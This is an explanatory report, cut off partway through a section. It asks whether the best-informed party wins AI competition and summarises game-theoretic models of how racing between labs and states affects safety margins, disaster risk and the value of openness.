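# Competition in AI development: does the party with the most information win, and what does racing do to safety?

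## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Competition in AI development is the contest among companies, and among the states that back them, to build more capable AI than their rivals and to build it sooner. These systems are mostly large models, which are programs that get their abilities from training on large amounts of text, images and other material rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies compete for customers, investment and staff. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, compete for the economic and military power they expect these models to bring.

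A common claim about competition in AI development is that whoever has the most information takes most of the gains. This claim usually comes with a worry that, if a lead is worth that much, developers will hurry and may reduce their safety margin to do so. A developer's safety margin is the time, testing, safeguards and extra caution it keeps between what it does and what it believes would be dangerous.

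The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In late 2026 they are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and a few others trying to catch up. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are several months or more behind, according to an estimate the China analyst Kyle Chan gave a US House committee.

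### Three meanings of "information"

People who claim that the party with the most information wins usually differ in what they mean by "information." Some mean data, some mean technical know-how, and some mean knowledge of what rivals are doing. One version of the claim could be true and the other two false.

**Data** is the text, images, recordings and user interactions that a system learns from. The best-known advocate of its importance is Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before he became a venture capitalist. Lee made his case in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Stanford Engineering quotes him as saying, "If data is the new oil, China is the new OPEC." NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reports that, in a talk on the book, he predicted China could overtake the United States in business AI in as few as two years.

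To support the slogan, Lee argued that the last significant breakthrough, deep learning (the training of many-layered networks that underlies current AI), was already nine years old and reasonably well understood. Young engineers could therefore build most applications without help from top researchers. In a speech hosted by Asia House in Singapore, he granted that the United States had 11 times as many researchers. But he held that when everyone knows the methods, the amount of data decides who has the better product, and that China had more data. The website of his own firm, Sinovation Ventures, lists data first among China's advantages and cites 50 times more mobile payment transactions. In a McKinsey interview that touched on self-driving vehicles, Lee added that a company that launches sooner collects data sooner and uses it to improve its algorithm. This loop would make a small early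 lead grow, so it extends his argument from who has the better product to who wins.

Lee was talking about applications, and told Fortune (2018) that the race was "to see who can implement faster and better not who can invent better". His examples included face recognition and payments, and he made the argument before general-purpose language models became the centre of the competition. Anyone who applies his claim to those models has to show separately that the loop works there. Lee also invested in Chinese AI companies for a living, though that doesn't refute his argument.

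**Know-how** covers the training methods, engineering knowledge and trained models that a developer holds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for its importance in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he names two things worth stealing. One is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. The other is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that let a developer get more ability out of the same computing power.

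Aschenbrenner based his estimate of the secrets' value on the rate at which algorithms improve. That rate is roughly half an order of magnitude a year, meaning that a developer needs about a third as much computing power each year to reach the same result. Two years of secret improvements would then equal a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years' worth a cluster a hundred times larger. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, so he valued the secrets at 10 to 100 times the computing power. For comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. The estimate extrapolates a trend and works only if the secrets stay secret, and Aschenbrenner thought they were leaking badly. His claim is therefore that know-how wins for a holder who can keep it secret. His evidence that anyone can is an analogy with quantitative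 trading firms, which keep their edge even though people there told him that an hour's conversation could give away the whole advantage.

**Knowledge of rivals** is what a developer or state knows about its competitors' capabilities, plans and safety work. Hannas and Chang (2023) made the case for it to a US Senate forum in *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios*. Both had managed the Central Intelligence Agency's collection of published Chinese scientific material before moving to Georgetown University. They described a "calibration problem" in which the United States had to decide how fast to move and how much risk to accept without knowing what its competitor was doing. By their count, China had some 100,000 people tracking foreign science and technology, while the United States probably had fewer than 100 analysts with the language and training to track China's.

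This fits the claim least closely. Hannas and Chang argued that a leader who cannot see its pursuer will probably lose the lead, not that the best-informed party takes everything. They also argued that good information lets a country avoid running "faster than needed", which is a reason to go slower. America's AI Action Plan of 2025 has since recommended that agencies monitor frontier AI projects abroad, as researchers at the think tank IAPS noted. Monitoring is still imperfect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had drawn closer to the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies anticipated.

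Specialists disagree about what China is trying to do, which is a major uncertainty in a race. Hannas and Chang wrote of China's embrace of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services.

A rival explanation is that the scarce resource is compute, the advanced chips on which developers train and run models, rather than information. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, holds that talent, data and algorithmic advances all matter but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so on this view a lead in chips becomes a lead in know-how.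 If that is right, how much information a developer has depends mostly on how much hardware it has. However, Anthropic is arguing for tighter chip controls against its own competitors, and its account of how Chinese labs have kept up leaves more room for know-how than the quoted line suggests. It credits their talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires part of the other's ability.

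### How large the prize is, and how easily a small lead wins it

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world", as the Associated Press reported in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017). This is the most quoted sentence about AI competition, but it is about the size of the prize and leaves open whether having more information helps a country become the leader. In the same remarks Putin called a monopoly strongly undesirable and promised to share Russia's know-how with other countries, which suggests he did not think a country wins by hoarding it.

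The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* page similarly says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Others doubt that there is a single thing to win. Anthropic's paper warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* suggests that being first may not be decisive, since frontier models are becoming easier to get and the advantage may go to whoever uses them best. To test the claim, this report counts competition as a race if developers gain by reaching some level of capability before their rivals, even if there is no finish line.

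People often confuse two properties of a race, though neither implies the other. A race is decisive when a small lead in performance usually wins it, and winner-takes-most when the winner receives most of the total reward.

If you hold 51 tickets in a raffle with one big prize and your neighbour holds the other 49, your chance of winning is only 51 percent. The raffle is winner-takes-all but hardly decisive, because a small lead barely improves your odds. A school sprint with an electronic timer is highly decisive, because a tenth of a second settles who wins, but the loser does almost as well as the winner if first prize is a large chocolate bar and second prize is a slightly smaller one.

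Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give decisiveness an exact form. Write *k*₁ and *k*₂ for the performance of two competitors and *m* for decisiveness. The first competitor's chance of winning is

*P*(1 wins) = e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)).

Each party's chance of winning depends only on the gap between *k*₁ and *k*₂ and on *m*, which sets how much that gap matters. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, about 73 percent when *m* is 10, and more than 99 percent when *m* is 50. When *m* is 0, each party has a 50 percent chance. In the limit as *m* grows, the better performer always wins, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed in an earlier, much-cited model of AI races. The formula does not include the size of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues give it a separate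 parameter, enmity, which measures how much worse off a party is when a rival wins safely than when it wins safely itself.

The everyday meaning of "decisive" can cause confusion here. When Aschenbrenner writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give a "decisive economic and military advantage", he is describing an enormous prize. That doesn't establish whether a lead of a few months would be enough to win it.

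### Why a race could thin safety margins

The worry about safety rests on an argument from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to release its model carefully, after full testing, or fast, with tests left out. If both decide alike, each wins half the time. If only one goes fast, it wins nine times out of ten. But every developer that goes fast creates a one-in-ten chance of an accident that costs each of the two companies 20, an expected loss of 2 apiece. The numbers are only an illustration. They give these average results:

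| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 7 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets −1 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

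Both developers going fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone switched to careful, its payoff would drop from 1 to −1. Both being careful is much better for everyone but is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 5 to 7 by switching to fast. Neither company has to be reckless or ill-informed for both to end up going fast. Each only has to count the 2 it expects to lose from its own haste and ignore the 2 its rival loses because of it, along with the losses to the public.

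The dilemma depends on the numbers, and it arises only when the race has both properties. If the race is less decisive, so that a developer going fast alone wins six times in ten rather than nine, that developer averages 4, less than the 5 it had by being careful. If it still wins nine times in ten but the reward is split more evenly, with 6 for the winner and 4 for the loser, it averages 3.8. In each case being careful is also the better reply to a fast rival, so both developers are careful and the dilemma disappears. In general, a developer gains by going fast when the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, exceeds its own expected loss from an accident.

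Aschenbrenner describes the same structure in lab security. He writes that security measures that slow one lab by 10 percent may hurt it against its competitors, but that American labs as a whole would be better off if all of them accepted the delay. This suggests that the solution is a limit that binds every competitor at once, since a developer that held back alone would end up in the −1 corner of the table.

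Developers and governments reason in these terms. Anthropic expects in its paper that if Chinese labs catch up with American ones or come close, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. The US Defense Department declared in its January 2026 AI strategy, according to The Cipher Brief, that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh the risks of moving imperfectly. Such statements are evidence of what people believe about the competition, but not that anyone has skipped a safety test because of it.

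Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want the American side to have a long lead, because a leader with time to spare can be more cautious. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety and a lead of one to two months leaves none. On this view, leaks are the danger, and concentrating information would help. Rendall and colleagues answer that trying to reach AGI first itself risks a race to the bottom on safety. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win. The argument for a long lead also has a gap, because a leader could use the extra time to get further ahead rather than to be careful.

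The two-by-two game leaves out that real developers choose repeatedly, see part of what their rivals do, and may find that customers pay for reliability. If one side is not competing for the same prize, as Chan's description of Chinese policy would imply, the table needs different payoffs for that side.

### What would have to be true

All three versions of the claim hold only if the race is winner-takes-most. If the runner-up earns nearly as much as the leader, having the most information may bring first place but not most of the gains. This can be tested for companies using market shares, revenues and prices, but there is little to measure yet for states, and the forecasts of world domination remain untested.

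For the claim to hold for data, more data must keep improving systems at the scale where the leaders already work, and rivals must be unable to buy, copy or generate a substitute. Researchers can test the first condition directly by training systems on different amounts of data and comparing the results. The second condition depends on markets, and the history of firms that once held far more data than their competitors provides evidence about it.

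For know-how to decide who wins, a discovery has to stay with its owner long enough to produce a lead, and it has to help more than the extra chips a rival could use instead. This can be tested by measuring how long others take to match a new capability and recording whether they do it through their own research, published papers, hired staff, distillation or theft. A rival that catches up quickly with far less computing power would be evidence against both Aschenbrenner's view and Anthropic's.

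For the claim to hold, knowledge of rivals must improve the holder's decisions, which is far from certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities can ease a race when the parties learn that they are far apart, or intensify it when they learn that they are close. Formal models can show which effect should prevail under stated assumptions, and experiments can show what people or language models choose in the same position. Neither can establish that a real company's board would make the same choices.

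The worry about safety could be right even if all three versions of the claim are wrong, because developers act on what they believe about the race. For the worry to be right, skipping precautions must speed up development, developers must think the speed could win them something large, and much of the harm must fall on others. The best evidence is developers' documented conduct, including release dates moved forward, tests cut short, policies loosened, and cases where a developer slowed down and its rivals did or did not overtake it. Earlier technology races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, add a few cases whose outcomes are known. Motives are hard to infer from conduct, since a company that shortens its testing may be afraid of a rival, short of money, or convinced that it was learning little from the tests.

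## Formal models of what rivals know about each other

In the careful-or-fast game, the two developers were equally able and neither could see what the other was doing. Real developers differ in ability, and each knows something about how it compares with its rivals. Theorists have modelled whether a race gets safer or more dangerous when rivals know more about each other. Secrecy is safer in some models and openness in others, mostly because the models differ in their assumptions about how easily a small lead wins and whether rivals have time to respond to each other.

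### When each team chooses its safety level once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016.

Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

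A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. That is enough to beat any completely safe rival, however capable, if μ is 0.5, but usually not if μ is 10.

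Every team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three states of knowledge.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster of ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

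*s* = μ/(*en*), and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(*en*).

If μ is as large as *en* or larger, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, and that there are two teams. A team wins with probability *x*/μ, so cutting safety by ε costs it ε*x*/μ. The gain is again *es* times the added chance of winning. That added chance is now ε/μ divided by 1 − *s*′, where *s*′ is the rate at which a team's chosen safety rises with its capability. (A slightly stronger rival is also slightly more careful, so the two scores lie closer together than the capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more rivals.) Setting gain equal to loss gives

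*s*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2μ/3 because it is the higher of two random draws. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) when μ is at most 1 + *e*, and (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) when μ is larger.

Finally, suppose that both teams know both capabilities. What matters then is the gap Δ between them. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team gives up as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

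*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

A higher safety level would let the second team overtake, and a lower one would add danger without helping the leader win. The gap between two teams averages μ/3, so the disaster probability is 1 − μ/(3*e*) when μ is at most *e*. For larger μ, it is *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²).

These formulas give the following risks of disaster with two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
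|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| ***e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5** | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| ***e* = 1, μ = 10** | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true knowledge.

The comparison between private and public knowledge is less one-sided. When μ is large, public knowledge is much more dangerous. With private knowledge, a careless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. Such races quickly become rare as μ grows, and the risk falls in proportion to 1/μ². With public knowledge, a close race is enough to produce a careless winner, and the risk falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

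The second row shows the opposite. When μ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, even the strongest possible team would choose a safety level of only one third if it couldn't see its rival's capability. With public knowledge, a leader that is 0.25 ahead can choose a level of one half, because its rival would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

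In this model, the most capable team wins in all three cases. If no team knows anything, all choose the same safety level, so capability alone decides the winner. If each team knows only its own capability, a stronger team chooses more safety but still has a higher score. If everything is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay in front. Knowledge therefore affects how much risk the winner takes, but not who wins. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowing about rivals wins races, because the teams always have equal amounts of information.

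Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the first case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that test their own models and can try their competitors' products are closer to the other two cases.

### When the better performer can lose

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the choice between capability and safety but added luck. In their model two states compete, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level. The logistic formula given earlier then determines each state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when decisiveness *m* is 1, and about 99 percent of the time when *m* is 10.

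Luck changes what a state gains by cutting precautions. When two states are exactly level, a small cut in safety by one greatly improves its chance of winning if *m* is 10. If *m* is 1, the cut barely changes that chance and is hardly worth the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk, unless it is zero, rises with decisiveness. When capabilities are public, they prove this only for the extremes, where a race that the better performer always wins is more dangerous than one decided by luck.

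Decisiveness also determines whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. In the paper's main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, the 2013 finding that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge holds only when decisiveness is high.

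As *m* falls and luck matters more in the race, the risk drops sooner under public knowledge than under private. With public knowledge, the danger comes from states that know they are evenly matched. They gain the most from a small cut in safety when *m* is high, so they quickly become more careful as it falls. With private knowledge, the danger comes mainly from weak states that don't know where they stand. They expect to be behind and take risks to catch up, and a little more luck hardly changes that.

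The extra danger of public knowledge doesn't keep growing with decisiveness either. If the better performer always wins, the 2013 formulas put the risk in this same example at about 49.5 percent under both private and public knowledge. Which is riskier therefore depends on the numbers, and neither model supports a general warning against letting rivals know about each other. At any level of decisiveness, however, states that know nothing are at least as safe as states that know only their own capability. That result is hard to use, since a developer can't easily avoid learning how good its own models are.

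Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields, where success depends on a lucky idea, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one or when the race is nearly over. By that reasoning, AI development becomes more decisive as developers get better at predicting what their next model will be able to do. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can itself lead states to take more risk.

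The paper illustrates its theory with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but offered no proof. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Sputnik, launched the same year as the boast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it also led the United States to speed up. These examples fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of knowledge (private or public) and gap (small or large). They also give more evidence about how fast states built things than about which precautions they skipped.

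In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and both sides then take fewer precautions. Precautions still slow each side down, but they protect it less because part of the danger now depends on what its rival does.

### When firms can respond to each other

In the models described so far, each side chooses only once, whereas real companies choose repeatedly and can react to what the other has done. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. The paper came out in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up.

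At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. A disaster can occur only when the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold. The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

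Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. Firms discount future profit at rate *r*. They care only about profit, so they ignore harm to the public.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing, in which both move along the threshold at speed *g*. The comparison is easiest to follow if the hazard λ is the same at every distance above the threshold. If both firms slow down together, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α because its own capability rises more slowly, but gets back (1 − *g*)β because its rival's does too. The net cost is (1 − *g*)(α − β). If a leader slows down alone, it gives up the full (1 − *g*)α, and it avoids the hazard only until its rival catches up. Comparing these costs with the hazard gives three regions:

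| Hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing. Firms can't sustain permanent pacing. |
| Between the two values | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing. Permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. |

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, so the two dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard equivalent to 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of its current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it races too.

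In this middle region, going fast is better only if the rival also goes fast, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it was better whatever the rival did. The result therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Public statements by AI executives fit this middle region. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

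Faster safety research lowers both dividing lines, which makes pacing easier to sustain. A higher hazard also helps, because firms have more to lose. The low-hazard region is still dangerous, because the hazard there is low only relative to the profits from going faster, and firms that race forever under a constant hazard will eventually cause a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh then ask what happens if firms can hide their progress. A developer's best model is often one it uses internally and has not released. In this version, each firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed lag *L*, when the rival deploys the model. A firm that stops pacing can race for a period *L* before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if its rival responds by racing.

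With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and up to 0.417 if the rival never notices. The two options are worth the same if the rival takes about 0.61 units of time to notice (the units have no calendar meaning). Each firm can deter the other from breaking away by threatening to race once it notices, but only if it would notice sooner than that. Otherwise, breaking away is worth more than pacing, and the firms stop pacing.

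Firms can't sustain pacing when the hazard is in the lowest region, even with a short lag, but they can sustain it with any lag when the hazard is in the highest. Openness about internal models matters in the region between them. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models. Openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

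This argument for openness assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. Nobody knows that about real AI systems, and two companies that disagreed about it could each think the other was breaking the agreement. The argument also assumes that the firms start level and face the same lag. The paper is a draft that other economists have had little time to check.

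### When a firm must see its rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined a related question two months earlier. In its model, firms develop at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some point the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue past that point.

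Delay weakens this reasoning because a firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival keeps developing, so the danger remains. In the paper's numerical example, never stopping becomes an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. With longer delays, both firms may race until disaster, although there are also equilibria in which they stop. With shorter delays, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may wait until the race has passed the limit.

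So far, each firm has been certain that its rival is willing to stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop under any conditions. If trust is low enough, all equilibria end in disaster. When trust and the speed of news are both intermediate, willing firms may stop at once or race forever. When both are high, the chance that two willing firms never stop shrinks rapidly as trust grows.

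Faster news doesn't always help when trust is limited. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The paper's formulas and example values then give these results:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 units of time | Willing firms may both stop at once, or nobody may ever stop |
| 1 unit | Nobody ever stops |
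| Half a unit | A willing firm may stop first and the other follow |

When news of whether a rival has stopped takes three units of time to arrive, a firm loses a lot by waiting for it, so two willing firms may stop together. When it takes one unit, the loss is small enough that each firm prefers to wait for confirmation, so neither stops and no confirmation comes. When it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow. Even then, two willing firms may never stop. The paper's upper limit on the chance of this is about 90 percent at this level of trust, but it falls below 1 percent if each firm gives the other an even chance of being willing.

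Partial improvements in monitoring can therefore make things worse when firms have little trust in each other. An agreement to slow down would need fast verification, and each side would need some reason to believe that the other wants the agreement to succeed.

### Why the models disagree about openness

The 2013 model and the two 2026 papers seem to give opposite advice because they are about different kinds of knowledge. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are. Each team chooses only once, so it can't reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one, and learning that a rival is close only makes risk-taking more tempting. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to it. Firms hold back because they expect their rivals to respond.

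In practice, an evaluator may find it hard to report that a company has kept to an agreed pace without also telling rivals roughly how good its unreleased models are. If the companies then find out that they are level, they again face the temptation described in the 2013 model. Whether they give in depends largely on how much of the race remains. A company that expects years of competition has to consider how rivals will respond, but one that believes the next model will decide the race has much less reason to, because a threat to race later means little once someone has won.

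*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which verification slows the race during development but makes it less stable in the final "breakout" stage. The case for openness is therefore strongest early, when leads are uncertain and nobody expects to finish soon. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason, as they expect decisiveness to be low at that time.

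The prize also differs between the models. The 2013 model has one prize, and the losers can only hope that the winner's AI works. In the 2026 papers, both firms keep earning profits, so a firm that falls behind still has something to protect. If AI competition is winner-takes-most, the 2013 model describes it better, and sustaining cooperation will be harder than Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest.

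### When only one side is informed

Every model so far treats rivals alike, but the claim that the best-informed party wins is about unequal knowledge, such as the imbalance Hannas and Chang described between China and the United States.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't analyse this case, but a simple version follows from their formulas. Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and one secretly learns its rival's capability *y*. The rival, unaware of this, chooses a safety level of *y*/2, as it would with private knowledge, and so scores *y*/2. The informed team has capability *x* and can beat that score with any safety level below *x* − *y*/2. Since losing is worth nothing to it, it wins whenever *x* is more than half of *y*.

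The informed team wins 75 percent of the time, up from 50 percent before the spying. Its chance of ending up with a working AI rises from 33 to 50 percent, and its rival's falls from 33 to 17 percent. The risk of disaster stays at 33 percent, because the informed team cuts precautions when it is behind and adds them when it is ahead. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the informed team wins 67 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster falls slightly, from 77.8 to 75.9 percent.

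Knowledge of rivals can thus decide who wins when only one side has it, but not when both do. The advantage is substantial but well short of certain victory. It also depends on the other side not knowing about the spying, because a team that knew would choose its safety level differently. This calculation doesn't cover that case.

Being better informed can also be a disadvantage. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, studied a research race between an established firm and a startup. Neither knows whether the invention is possible. Each pays a running cost while it tries, the first to succeed gets a patent and all the profit, and a firm that quits can't return. The firms are equally good at research and differ only in that the established firm has more reliable private information about whether the invention is possible. Each firm can see when the other quits.

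The less-informed startup can win more often and earn more. When the gap in information is large, this is the only equilibrium.

For example, suppose the invention has a 50 percent chance of being possible, and research is worth its cost only if that chance is above 12 percent. The established firm's indication is right 90 percent of the time, and the startup's is right 60 percent of the time. If the established firm gets a bad indication, it puts the chance at 10 percent and quits. If the startup got a good indication, it sees the established firm quit, puts the chance at about 14 percent, and carries on alone for a while, sometimes succeeding. With any other combination of indications, the firms end up quitting at the same time and have equal chances of success, so the startup comes out ahead overall.

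The established firm loses because it has little to learn from a poorly informed rival, so it doesn't wait to find out what the startup knows. The startup waits because it has a lot to learn. When Awaya and Krishna changed the model so that firms could no longer see each other quit, the better-informed firm earned more.

The startup in this model gains by combining its own weak evidence with what it learns from watching a better-informed competitor. A frontier developer that visibly abandons a line of research could help a smaller rival in the same way. However, the model includes neither AI nor a risk of disaster, and the information in it is about the technology, so it is closer to know-how than to knowledge of rivals.

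Awaya and Krishna show that each firm's profit still rises with the quality of its own information, even for the established firm, which loses more often. Companies therefore have good reason to gather all the information they can, and their doing so is not evidence that the best-informed one will win.

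## Formal models of the prize, the number of rivals and shared risk

In the careful-or-fast game, both developers went faster than either would have liked, because each ignored the harm its haste did to the other. Researchers have used more recent models to study how strong this effect is and how it changes with the prize, the number of competitors and the severity of a disaster.

### Racing when success has a negative value

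Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

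The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain by reaching AGI and above which it expects to lose but races anyway. In a June article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that firms race despite the expected loss because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

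In a made-up example, two firms race to build AGI, and whichever gets there first has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster gives each firm a payoff of −20. Otherwise the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. Reaching AGI first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and letting the rival get there first is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. Both firms would prefer a world without AGI, which is worth 0 to them, but neither drops out because −2 is better than −8.

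This could explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while they keep building, and why some ask for regulation that would slow everyone. But executives may also act this way because they think that a disaster is unlikely, or that rivals would be more careless.

The critical number also matters for policies that limit chips or other resources. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. To follow this advice, a government would have to know which side of the critical number the industry is on, which depends on how firms weigh winning against disaster.

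### Three labs racing, and the same labs under a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the difference between racing and coordination. The model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

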